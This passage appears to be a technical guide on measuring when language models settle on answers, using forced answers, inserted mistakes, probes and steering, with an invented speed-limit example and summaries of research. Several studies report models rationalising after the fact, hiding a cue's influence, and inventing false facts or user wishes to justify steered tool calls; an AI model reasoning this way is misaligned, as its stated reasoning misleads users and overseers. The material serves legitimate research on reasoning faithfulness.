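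If the reversed studies are as strong as the originals, the evidence pushes the log-odds up by some amount e in one set and down by e in the other. Whatever the model brought to the task is the same in both. The log-odds are 1.99 and 0.58, so

evidence = (1.99 − 0.58) / 2 = 0.71

lean = (1.99 + 0.58) / 2 = 1.28

A lean of 1.28 corresponds to a probability of 78%. The evidence term shows that a six-to-one split in the studies roughly doubled the odds, which is a small effect if the studies are sound. The model responded to the evidence, but its view of the limit came mostly from elsewhere. If it had given 88% for both sets, the evidence term would be zero, and the findings it cited would have had no influence on its conclusion.

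As with the reversed studies in the previous section, the model might reasonably find one version less believable, so the two sets may not be equally strong. It might also recognise a well-known study and notice that the result is wrong. Removing names, places and dates makes that less likely.

The tester can also ask the model which change in the evidence would alter its conclusion, then make that change in a new run. For the speed limit, a model might reply that two large studies showing no effect would change its conclusion. If the tester adds two such studies and the answer stays the same, the model's reply was wrong. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) uses a similar check for alerts about possible money laundering. The flip rate, which measures whether the changes a system proposes reverse its decision, was 0.41 with retrieval alone and 0.58 when the researchers added a step to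 validate the proposed changes.

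## Interrupting the reasoning to find when the answer settles

A tester can find out when a model settles on its answer by stopping the reasoning at several points and making the model answer immediately. Comparing final answers can't show this. A model that reads the ten speed-limit studies, writes forty sentences of reasoning and answers "yes" could have settled on "yes" before it wrote the first sentence or only when it reached the last.

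### Forcing an answer at each step

The tester lets the model reason and answer as usual, then saves the chain of thought and splits it into sentences. The cut points run from before the first sentence to after the last. At each one, the tester gives the model the original prompt, the reasoning up to that point, the marker that ends its reasoning, and the opening words of an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The model completes the sentence, and the tester records the answer and its probability. Each answer comes from a separate copy of the text, so it can't influence the others. The tester must be able to edit the model's reasoning, which usually requires an open-weight model.

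The settling point is the earliest cut point whose answer matches the answers at all later cut points. *Settle* (2026), which describes a way to train models to stop reasoning sooner, uses this definition. In its example, the forced answer reaches 107, changes to 106 and later returns to 107, so the model had not settled when it first gave 107.

Here is an invented trace for the speed-limit question, after the model has read all ten studies:

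| Last sentence before the cut | Probability of "yes" | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| (no reasoning yet) | 58% | yes |
| 1. Seven of the ten studies found fewer injuries. | 71% | yes |
| 2. Three found no change, so the falls may have another cause. | 44% | no |
| 3. But those three were too small to detect a typical fall. | 88% | yes |
| 4. Simple before-and-after comparisons can mislead. | 85% | yes |
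| 5. Most of the seven used comparison towns. | 92% | yes |
| 6. The limit probably reduces injuries. | 97% | yes |

The model settles after the third sentence, halfway through. The remaining sentences raise the probability from 88% to 97% but don't change the answer.

The settling point depends on how the tester treats brief changes in the answer. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, found about three such changes per chain of thought on multiple-choice and numeric questions. They count a new answer only after it has lasted for a set number of steps. If the tester requires two steps here, the single "no" is not counted and the settling point moves to before the first sentence. The tester should choose the rule before looking at the results, and report the settling point with and without it.

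*‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (Koh, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models sometimes kept reasoning after the marker that should have ended it, and did so for longer when more of the original reasoning had been cut. Supplying the start of the answer format, so that the next token has to be the answer, largely avoids this. *OS-Pruner* (2026) reports that without such a format, a small DeepSeek model kept reasoning in its answer when its original reasoning was cut off very early.

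The exact wording of the added phrase may matter less. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compares four versions. Accuracy ranged from 67.3% to 68.7% on a mathematics test and was identical on a logic test. But these comparisons used complete chains of thought, and the wording could matter more when the reasoning is cut off early.

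The tester should also read some of the raw text. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a limit of 1,024 tokens made reasoning appear to help a model avoid committing to a wrong answer. But 31 of the 35 runs with no committed answer had run out of tokens in the middle of the reasoning. The apparent benefit disappeared with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

### Deleting the reasoning or inserting a mistake

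The method of forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning comes from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They used it on a 175-billion-parameter assistant across eight multiple-choice tests, with 100 chains of thought per question. The chains averaged four sentences, which is short by current standards.

In a companion test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence of the model's reasoning and let it continue. One question asked what share of a population owned at least four televisions, given that 30% owned at least one and 24% of those owned four or more. The correct answer is 7.2%. When they changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

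The table shows four of the eight tests. The last two columns are averages over all the places where the researchers cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

| Test | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Answer differed after a cut | Answer differed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% | 66% | 12% | 23% |
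| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so reasoning can influence an answer without making it much more likely to be right. On ARC Easy, the model could answer nearly all the questions correctly without reasoning, so the reasoning had little to change.

Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which gave the model the same amount of extra text to process but no content. Accuracy did not improve, so the extra processing alone couldn't explain the gains from reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a simpler test that replaces the whole chain of thought with a single "..." and checks whether the answer changes. This takes little compute, but it would miss what happened in the speed-limit trace, where the answer is "yes" without the reasoning,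 "no" partway through it, and "yes" again at the end.

An unchanged answer after an inserted mistake is also ambiguous. The model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Some of the inserted mistakes may not have been mistakes, since Lanham and colleagues judged only that at least 80% were plausible.

A tester can also swap reasoning between models. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) did this with three training stages of one small model, Olmo-3-7B, on addition problems. All three stages were more accurate when given reasoning from the last stage, which suggests that the text itself contained useful information.

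### Recall questions and multi-step questions

Newer models write much longer chains of thought, and how much of this text affects the answer depends heavily on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recalling facts, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer.

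They predicted each model's final answer from partial reasoning in three ways. They forced the model to answer at that point, trained a probe (a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations), and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far. Gemini had to name the answer the model had committed to in the text, or reply "N/A" if there wasn't one.

On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before Gemini could find it in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast forced answers and Gemini's readings improved. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.505 on MMLU-Redux and 0.010 on GPQA-Diamond. The two benchmarks were closer for GPT-OSS, at 0.334 and 0.185. When the probe replaced forced answers, the figures for DeepSeek-R1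 were similar, at 0.417 and 0.012.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to explain the historical term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in the final answer was above 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Another question was what a line of code would print in Python 3. The model first favoured the Python 2 answer, and the probe's confidence in it rose to 90%. At step 38, the model considered the difference between the versions and switched answers, so high confidence at one cut point doesn't prove that a model has settled.

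Among DeepSeek-R1 and its smaller versions, the probe could generally predict more of the final answers at the start of the reasoning when the model was larger. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues similarly found that a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than a 175-billion-parameter one on seven of the eight tests. Larger models may simply be able to answer more of the questions without reasoning.

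### A sudden shift to the final answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked at how the answer forms when reasoning does help. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model on two mathematics tests, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA-Diamond. After each sentence of reasoning, they made the model answer and recorded the probability of the answer it gave.

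This probability usually jumped instead of rising gradually. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the largest rise from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary. In the speed-limit trace, it's the third sentence, where the leading answer changes from "no" (56%) to "yes" (88%).

The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. In many chains of thought, the model went straight to its final answer, but in others it first made one or more confident wrong guesses, and those chains were more than twice as long.

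To check that the text before the boundary mattered more, the researchers changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by up to 5 and forced the model to answer again. The table shows how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison isn't quite even, because the model saw only the reasoning up to the boundary when the changes came before it, but also saw the intact earlier part when they came after it. Changing half the later numbers still altered the answer in 28% of runs, so errors in the later text could influence the answer. Perhaps the model copied a corrupted result from the end of its reasoning.

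The selection of questions also limits what we can conclude from these positions. Scalena et al. left out questions that the model answered correctly without reasoning, and questions where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. This makes sense for studying how reasoning produces an answer, but it excludes many of the questions on which a model settles immediately. It may also be why difficulty seemed to matter less here than in Boppana and colleagues' experiments.

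### How much text follows the last change

Datta and colleagues kept the questions that settle immediately. They tested models from the Qwen3 family and GPT-OSS-20B on multiple-choice questions, numeric problems, writing a search query and choosing a software tool. For Qwen3-4B, they report that the answer changed on only 32% of questions overall, and that the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The results by task differ widely:

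| Task (Qwen3-4B) | Answer never changed | Never changed, after smoothing | Tokens after last change | Tokens after last change, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 59% | 67% | 555 | 867 |
| Numeric problems | 19% | 24% | 847 | 1,193 |
| Search query | 54% | 63% | 148 | 107 |
| Choosing a tool | 98% | 99% | 647 | 856 |

The 760 tokens match the average of the smoothed figures, while counting every change gives about 550 tokens. The 32% also depends heavily on the tool task, where the answer almost never changed.

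When Datta and colleagues removed all of the reasoning, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 60 on numeric problems. Reasoning changed a minority of the multiple-choice answers, but enough of those changes were corrections to make it useful.

Settling early is also a poor guide to whether the answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, accuracy was only 5%, yet the answer never changed in 39% of the chains of thought.

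Forecasting is closer to the speed-limit question than algebra is, because the model has to weigh incomplete evidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, when the model was forced to answer before reasoning, its answer matched the most common one it gave after reasoning on 67% of test questions. The reasoning mostly increased the model's confidence in the answer it already favored.

### When the derivation and the answer disagree

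If a model settles early, its written reasoning may not lead to the answer it has settled on. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for such cases in nine open models on seven reasoning tests. They used the logit lens, which converts a model's internal activations into probabilities for the next token, instead of forcing an answer. After each step, they checked whether the correct answer had a probability above 30% and whether it had appeared in the text. The two checks agreed on 61.9% of steps.

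In 58% of the detected mismatches, the probability barely changed from one step to the next while the model kept writing. Cutting the reasoning at one of these steps gave accuracy about 8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, which suggests the text that followed was no longer needed to reach the answer.

The clearest conflict came from Llama 3.1 8B on a physics question. The internal reading gave option B, 1.58 m/s, at least 89% throughout 15 steps, but the written calculation arrived at 0.5 m/s. The model then wrote that its result matched none of the options. The text alone showed a failed calculation and no sign of a preference for B. In another case, the internal reading gave B 72% while the model endorsed C in its text. In a case like this, the model may favour the letter B rather than the answer beside it, and a tester can check this by reordering the options.

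Conflicts this stark are probably much rarer than Li and colleagues' "contradictory states" category suggests. They put 15.5% of detections in that category, but it also covers steps where the text hadn't reached the answer yet. It overlapped almost completely with their category for settling early, with a correlation of 0.94.

The measure also tracks only the correct answer, so a model committed to a wrong answer looks uncommitted. For a disputed question such as the speed limit, the tester would have to track both "yes" and "no". The logit lens may also be better at detecting that a model is about to write an answer than that it has worked one out. In one mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-14B derived a minimum of 16 while the reading for that answer was still zero. The reading rose to 100% only at the next step, when the model stated the result.

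### What a forced answer can miss

A forced answer is the model's best response when it has to stop, which may differ from the answer it was heading towards. *The Detection-Extraction Gap* (2026) compares this to making a student write a final answer mid-calculation. Some forced answers had the right size but the wrong sign, or were off by one, even though the model reached the right answer when allowed to continue. The gap narrowed towards the end of the reasoning, where stopping to answer is more natural.

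The tester can check this by letting the model continue freely about 20 times from the same cut point. In the speed-limit trace, the forced answer after the second sentence is "no". If 19 of 20 free continuations from there end in "yes", the model was already likely to finish with "yes", even though it couldn't yet justify that answer. If only 11 do, the outcome was still open. Free continuations take far more computation than forced answers, so it makes sense to use them only near the point where the answer appears to settle.

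Early settling is also normal for easy questions, where it isn't a sign of bias. A model asked for 7 × 8 will give 56 at every cut point, and any explanation it writes will be post-hoc.

The most important limitation of this method as a test of confirmation bias is that every cut comes after the model has processed the prompt, so a model that settles on an answer before its first sentence of reasoning may still have compared all ten studies fairly.

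### Comparing settling points with different evidence

To find out whether the evidence mattered, the tester can measure when the answer to the same question settles with favourable studies, with unfavourable studies and with no studies. The unfavourable studies should be copies of the favourable ones with the findings reversed, so that the methods are identical. The runs without studies should include neutral text of similar length, because prompt length may itself affect the reasoning. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes a similar control, using documents that contain no evidence and are within 10% of the real evidence's length.

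Three models might give these results:

| | Favourable studies | Neutral text | Unfavourable studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | "yes" from the start | "yes" from the start | "yes" from the start |
| Model B | "yes" from the start | settles on "yes" after 60% of the reasoning | "no" from the start |
| Model C | "yes" from the start | "yes" from the start | "no" at first, settles on "yes" after 70% |

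The two models look identical when tested only with favourable studies. Model B's answer depends on the findings, even though it settles before the model writes any reasoning. Model A gives the same answer whatever the studies found, as one would expect if it had decided before reading them. But the tester should also check the probabilities. If "yes" starts at 99% with favourable studies and 75% with unfavourable ones, model A did take the findings into account, but they weren't strong enough to reverse its answer.

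Model C's answer initially follows the unfavourable studies and then returns to "yes". The reasoning between those two points is the best place to look for a double standard. If the model rejects the unfavourable studies for being small but accepts favourable studies of the same size, it is weighing the evidence to suit its answer. Spending longer on the unfavourable studies does not show this by itself, since a surprising result deserves a closer look.

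One chain of thought per condition won't be enough, because the answer could settle at a different point in another run. With three conditions, 20 chains per condition and seven cut points per chain, the tester needs 420 forced answers, most of them only a token or two long. It also helps to report each settling point both as a number of sentences and as a share of the chain. A model that settles at the tenth sentence is halfway through a chain of 20 sentences but only a fifth of the way through a chain of 50, so the share alone could make it seem to have decided sooner when it only wrote more afterwards.

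## Reading the answer from internal activity before the reasoning starts

Forcing a model to answer early may produce a different answer from the one it was heading towards. A tester with access to the model's internals can avoid this by reading the answer from its activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. For the speed-limit question, the tester could read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning.

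### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers, usually a few dozen. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, and each list is often several thousand numbers long.

One of the simplest probes, the difference-of-means probe, needs only two averages of these lists. The tester runs the model on several hundred yes-or-no questions, saves the activations from one layer at the last token of each prompt, and sorts them by the answer the model eventually gave. The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

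w = μ_yes − μ_no

To score a new question with activations x, the tester measures how closely x points in the direction of w:

score = (x · w) / (|x| × |w|)

The score runs from −1 to 1. If each list had only two numbers, the averages might be (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no", so w would be (2, −1). A question with activations (4, 1) would score 0.76 and one with (1, 3) would score −0.14, so the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the first.

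The usual measure of a probe is its AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. If three "yes" questions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two "no" questions score 0.5 and 0.1, the "yes" question scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

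A high AUC shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but the model may not be using it. If a model mostly answers "yes" to questions about road safety and "no" to questions about diet, a probe that only detects the topic will score well. Steering tests for an effect. The tester adds a multiple of the probe direction to the activations while the model is running and checks whether the answer changes:

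x′ = x + αw

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". Any large disturbance can change some answers, so the tester also needs runs with an equally large push in an unrelated direction.

### Answers that a probe can read early

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, tested five instruction-tuned models that had not been trained to reason at length. The models came from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families and had 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks had two possible answers. One task asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima. The researchers trained probes on 500 questions per task and tested them on another 500, using the activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:". They randomly swapped options A and B so that the probes could not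 succeed by detecting a preference for a letter.

The accuracy figures below are averages over the five models.

| Task | AUC before reasoning | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | 78% | 80% |
| Whether an action is appropriate | 0.99 to 1.00 | 86% | 86% |
| Whether a sports sentence is plausible | 0.81 to 0.96 | 72% | 82% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 69% | 78% |

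Cox and colleagues point out that the probes were weakest on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. This would make sense if the models worked out those answers while writing, but probe performance doesn't closely track the gain from reasoning. Reasoning helped almost as much on the sports task, where the probes did much better. On logical deduction, the model that gained most from reasoning, Gemma 2 9B, also had the highest AUC, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest. A low AUC can also mean that a model's final answers are erratic, since no probe can reliably predict an answer that varies from run to run.

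A model can still change an answer that a probe reads early. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with "...", the models changed at most 20% of their answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But when the researchers supplied misleading reasoning for the opposite answer, the models changed between 52% and 78% of their answers on the anachronism task, where the probes were almost perfect.

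An early reading also can't show what the model will do in a particular run. Apart from rounding differences, every run of the same prompt has the same activations up to the prompt's last token. If a model answers "yes" in 76% of runs, the probe gives the same score before every "yes" and every "no". *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model was told to choose secretly from ten options. Its later answers were spread across all ten because nothing in the transcript distinguished one run's choice from another's. When the context contained a particular choice, the model's later preference matched it in about 99% of continuations.

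### What steering did to the answers and the reasoning

Steering along the probe direction flipped more answers than steering by the same amount in a random direction. Random steering also flipped many answers, levelling off at around 50%, the rate expected from a model so disrupted that it guesses. A 50% flip rate along the probe direction would therefore prove little. The gap between probe and random steering was widest in the two largest models, mainly because random steering affected them less.

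Some of the steered models made false claims that supported their new answers. When the researchers pushed a model towards "yes" on a sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases the facts were right but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

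Cox and colleagues argue that steering can't simply have broken the models, because a model needs intact reasoning to invent a premise that fits its conclusion. This is a good argument for answers with invented premises and a conclusion that follows from them, but GPT-5-mini classified only 47 of a random sample of 200 flipped answers that way. Another 40 had true premises and a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 had both faults, so damage to the model may explain many of the flips.

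The researchers also steered every token the models wrote, including the final answer. Some of the effect may come from directly making "yes" or "no" more likely, without changing any earlier decision. A tester could rule this out by switching the steering off just before the answer.

The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model (one trained to reason at length before it answers). The AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower on the other three tasks. Steering flipped barely more answers than random pushes did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models work out most of the answer in the chain of thought.

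### Deciding whether to call a tool

Other reasoning models have shown a much stronger early signal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the first token of reasoning, the probes' AUC was above 0.9 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. It dipped when the reasoning was about 5% complete and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions before the reasoning matched those at the end more than 80% of the time.

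They then steered the models towards or away from a tool call, using 100 new examples for each direction. They report flips in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark. With the strongest steering and reasoning turned on, the rates were:

| | When2Call, call prevented | When2Call, call induced | BFCL, call prevented | BFCL, call induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 49% | 62% | 26% | 53% |
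| GLM-Z1-9B | 11% | 21% | 58% | 79% |

A similarly large push in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no decisions, so disruption alone is an unlikely explanation.

The models often made up a justification for the new decision. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it set the volume to 100 as if that would start the song. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the changes in behaviour. They agreed on how to classify 58 of the When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool, and they classified 53 of those as cases where the model had invented facts, settings or user wishes.

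These decisions came before the reasoning but after the model had read the evidence, because the prompt already listed the available tools. On When2Call that list could be empty, which would give the model good reason to "decide" at once not to call a tool. A probe could also score well partly by detecting features of the prompt, such as an empty tool list.

Reasoning may also have contributed to the flips. At the strongest setting on When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of cases when Qwen3-4B reasoned first but only 29% when it didn't. If the reasoning only justified a decision the model had already made, the two rates would probably be similar. But the researchers steered every token, so a long chain of thought also gave the steering more chances to affect the decision.

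### Why reasoning models gave different results

Both studies included GPT-OSS 20B. Esakkiraja and colleagues found a strong signal in it before the reasoning began, although its early readings agreed less with its later ones than the other two models' did. The difference in AUC therefore probably has more to do with the tasks than with reasoning models in general. The prompt is often enough to determine whether a tool fits, while solving a logic puzzle takes several steps. Boppana and colleagues' probes showed a similar contrast between recall questions and multi-step science questions.

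The steering results are harder to reconcile. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer GPT-OSS because they thought it needed a different technique. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. Cox and colleagues steered it with their ordinary method, so their result could mean that the early signal has little influence on the answer, or only that the method doesn't suit this kind of model. Esakkiraja and colleagues also began steering earlier, while the model was still reading the prompt. Cox and colleagues began with the first token the model wrote, which was too late to affect how it read the question.

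Some independent evidence supports the view that GPT-OSS relies on its written reasoning. Boppana and colleagues compared when a model reconsidered its answer in the text with when the probe's reading shifted suddenly. The written reconsideration tended to come after the internal shift in DeepSeek-R1 on recall questions, but before it in GPT-OSS. However, training models to reason can't alone explain why steering failed, since Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B were also trained to reason. Steering Qwen3-4B on Cox and colleagues' four tasks would help separate the effects of model, task and method.

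### Predicting whether a cue will change the answer

Researchers can also probe for an influence on the answer instead of the answer itself. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) asked three small open models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted cue, which was an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a metadata tag. They labelled a response as motivated if the model switched to the cued answer. For the expert and metadata cues, they left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the cue.

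Before the reasoning began, the probes distinguished motivated responses from all others with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.82, which is well above chance but far from reliable for a single response.

They also tried a narrower task: determining whether a model that gave the cued answer would have given it without the cue. The probe applied before the reasoning did about as well as GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model that read the complete chain of thought. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano, though its advantage was smaller for Llama than for Qwen and Gemma. A more capable model reading the chain of thought might have closed some of the gap.

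Another probe predicted which option the cue had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU with the expert cue, its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, close to chance (25%) in the middle, and 95% near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the cue as it approaches its answer. But the cue remained in the prompt, where the model could use it at any point, so low accuracy in the middle doesn't mean that the model had lost access to the cue. High accuracy doesn't mean that the cue decided the answer either, because the probe could identify the cued option even when the model chose another one.

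The labels are also weak because each answer came from a single run at temperature zero, which doesn't show how close the model was to choosing another answer. If it barely preferred B to C, almost any change to the prompt could switch its answer to C, and the response would count as motivated if the cue named C. A probe trained on such labels would partly learn to detect questions on which the model is undecided. Mirtaheri and Belkin could reduce this problem by running each prompt 50 times and labelling a response as motivated only if the cue raises the cued answer's share by, say, 30 percentage points.

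### Reading the probe before and after the evidence

All three studies took their earliest readings after the model had processed the whole prompt, so they share the main limitation of forced answers. To find out whether the model leaned towards "yes" before it read the evidence, the tester has to take a reading before the first study in the prompt.

A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at a token can't contain anything from later tokens. The tester puts the question first, then a fixed phrase such as "Here are the studies:", then the ten studies, then the question again. The tester reads the activations at the colon before the studies and again at the end of the prompt. The first reading is therefore the same whether the studies favour the limit or the tester has reversed their findings.

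The repeated question matters because models can have trouble using evidence that comes after a question. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 models on reading-comprehension questions with four options. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when the question and options came first, which was hardly better than with no passage. The options' activations could not contain any information from a passage that came later. Repeating the options after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points. Without the repetition, a tester could easily mistake a model that struggles with the layout for one that had already decided.

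However, the effect of the layout varies. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, which answers questions about images. When the question came before the image, preventing the answer from drawing directly on the image lowered accuracy by about 10 points, so the model was using evidence that came after the question.

To train the probes, the tester needs several hundred other questions, ideally about similar policies. The tester trains the first probe on the activations at the colon, labelled with the answer the model usually gives without any studies, and the second on the activations at the end of the prompt, labelled with the answer it usually gives after reading the studies. As with evidence pools, the evidence should oppose the model's starting position in half of the questions. Otherwise, the first probe could predict the final answer just because the evidence happened to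 support the starting position.

Here are invented results for a set of test questions, showing how often the final answer was "yes":

| Reading before the evidence | Evidence favours "yes" | Evidence favours "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 95% | 70% |
| "no" | 60% | 20% |

Reversing the evidence changes the share by 25 points in the first row and 40 in the second. Switching rows changes it by 35 points when the evidence favours "yes" and 50 when it favours "no". This model uses the evidence, but its starting position has a larger effect. If it had decided in advance and ignored the evidence, the two figures in each row would match.

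A tester could record the model's starting position more simply by asking the question in separate runs without the studies. A probe, however, can take a reading after every study. These readings show which studies changed the model's position, without requiring interim answers that could influence later ones. This requires training probes at those points in the text, or at least checking that one probe works at all of them.

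Steering can then test whether the early lean affects how the model reads the evidence. The tester pushes the activations towards "yes" only at the tokens before the studies. If the model then rates the same unfavourable study as weaker than it did without steering, the lean has affected its reading. A change in the final answer alone is less informative, because the model could draw on the altered tokens directly when it answers.

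### Experiments that come close to this design

In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered models towards a belief about how often a coin landed heads, then showed them sixteen more tosses. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the new tosses undid the belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. In a third model, whose design relies less on attention, the belief persisted despite the new tosses. The experiment tested only beliefs about a coin.

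The coin also shows that a single reading can miss how firmly a model holds a view. Someone who starts with no idea of the coin's bias should give the next toss a 50% chance of heads after seeing one head in two tosses, or twenty in forty. One more head should raise the estimate to 60% in the first case but only to 51% in the second. A probe that reads 50% in both cases doesn't show this difference, so the tester has to see how the model responds to evidence.

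Three other experiments each contain part of the design:

- *Not One Belief* (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers, froze it, and read it again after the user had replied. The probe predicted whether the first answer was correct, and what came between the readings was a user's message rather than a body of evidence.
- *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026) took readings before and after asking a model to judge a candidate answer. The AUC rose from 0.741 to 0.812. Here the material came first and the question second, so the early reading could already reflect the material.
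- *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) used diffusion language models, which fill in a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. A token's position doesn't shield it from later text in these models. The researchers instead inserted supporting, opposing or no evidence at a chosen step, and kept the runs identical until then.

None of these experiments follows a model's lean on a disputed question through a mixed set of real studies.

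### What a probe may be detecting instead

Probes can pick up how hard a question is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model's eventual answer would be correct with an AUC of 0.758, using only responses that had not yet stated an answer. A model that is uncertain of its answer is easier to sway, so Mirtaheri and Belkin's probes may have partly detected this uncertainty. A tester can check this by comparing only questions that the model answers with similar consistency without the cue, such as those where it gives its usual answer in 60% to 80% of runs. Difficulty is less of a problem for a probe that separates "yes" from "no", unless the model tends to answer "no" when a question is hard.

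Once a model has read the evidence, a probe may detect what the studies found instead of what the model concluded from them. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) controlled for this by pairing causal questions that came with identical evidence, which was relevant to only one of them. With the full prompt, a probe on a Qwen2.5 model got both questions right in 21 of 49 pairs. With the evidence removed, or with only the evidence, it didn't get both right in any pair. This control matters even more when agents do their own searching. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that the similarity of the retrieved text across runs was a better predictor of how consistently an agent behaved than the similarity of its activations.

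Choosing the layer with the best result can also make a useless probe look informative. With 20 "yes" and 20 "no" test questions, a useless probe's AUC has a standard error of about 0.09. If 30 layers gave independent results, the highest AUC among them would average about 0.69. Cox and colleagues' tests were large enough for this to matter little, but *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a case in which the conclusion depended entirely on the choice of layer and baseline. The tester should choose the layer on a separate set of questions, then repeat the entire procedure with shuffled labels to see what AUC chance produces. The best layer for a probe may also be the wrong one for steering. In tests of 41 models acting as judges, *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) found that changing the activations altered the verdict at earlier layers than those where a probe could first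 read it.

The speed-limit question can't supply its own training data, so the probe has to be trained on other questions and still work on this one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Does a Language Model Commit?* that probes can fail to carry over even between similar tasks. On simple arithmetic questions, probes trained and tested on one wording tracked Qwen3-4B's leaning closely, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96. They did much worse on new wordings, although a probe trained on several wordings worked well on all of them. But the probes in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), trained to predict which verdicts would change when two answers were swapped, also worked on a second benchmark. The tester should train on varied topics and wordings and keep one whole topic aside for testing.

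A general-purpose reader is a language model already trained to answer questions about another model's activations, so it needs no new training. *Committed Before Reasoning* used one on Qwen3-8B, which had to say whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. Just before Qwen3-8B stated its choice, the reader answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive", so Qwen3-8B may have favoured walking until late in its reasoning.

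The reader's results depended heavily on how the question was worded, however. In 16 runs where Qwen3-8B was already writing "walk", the reader found that answer twice when asked "What answer is this model going to give?" and 11 times when asked "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" A tester therefore has to check each wording on cases with a known answer before trusting a negative result.

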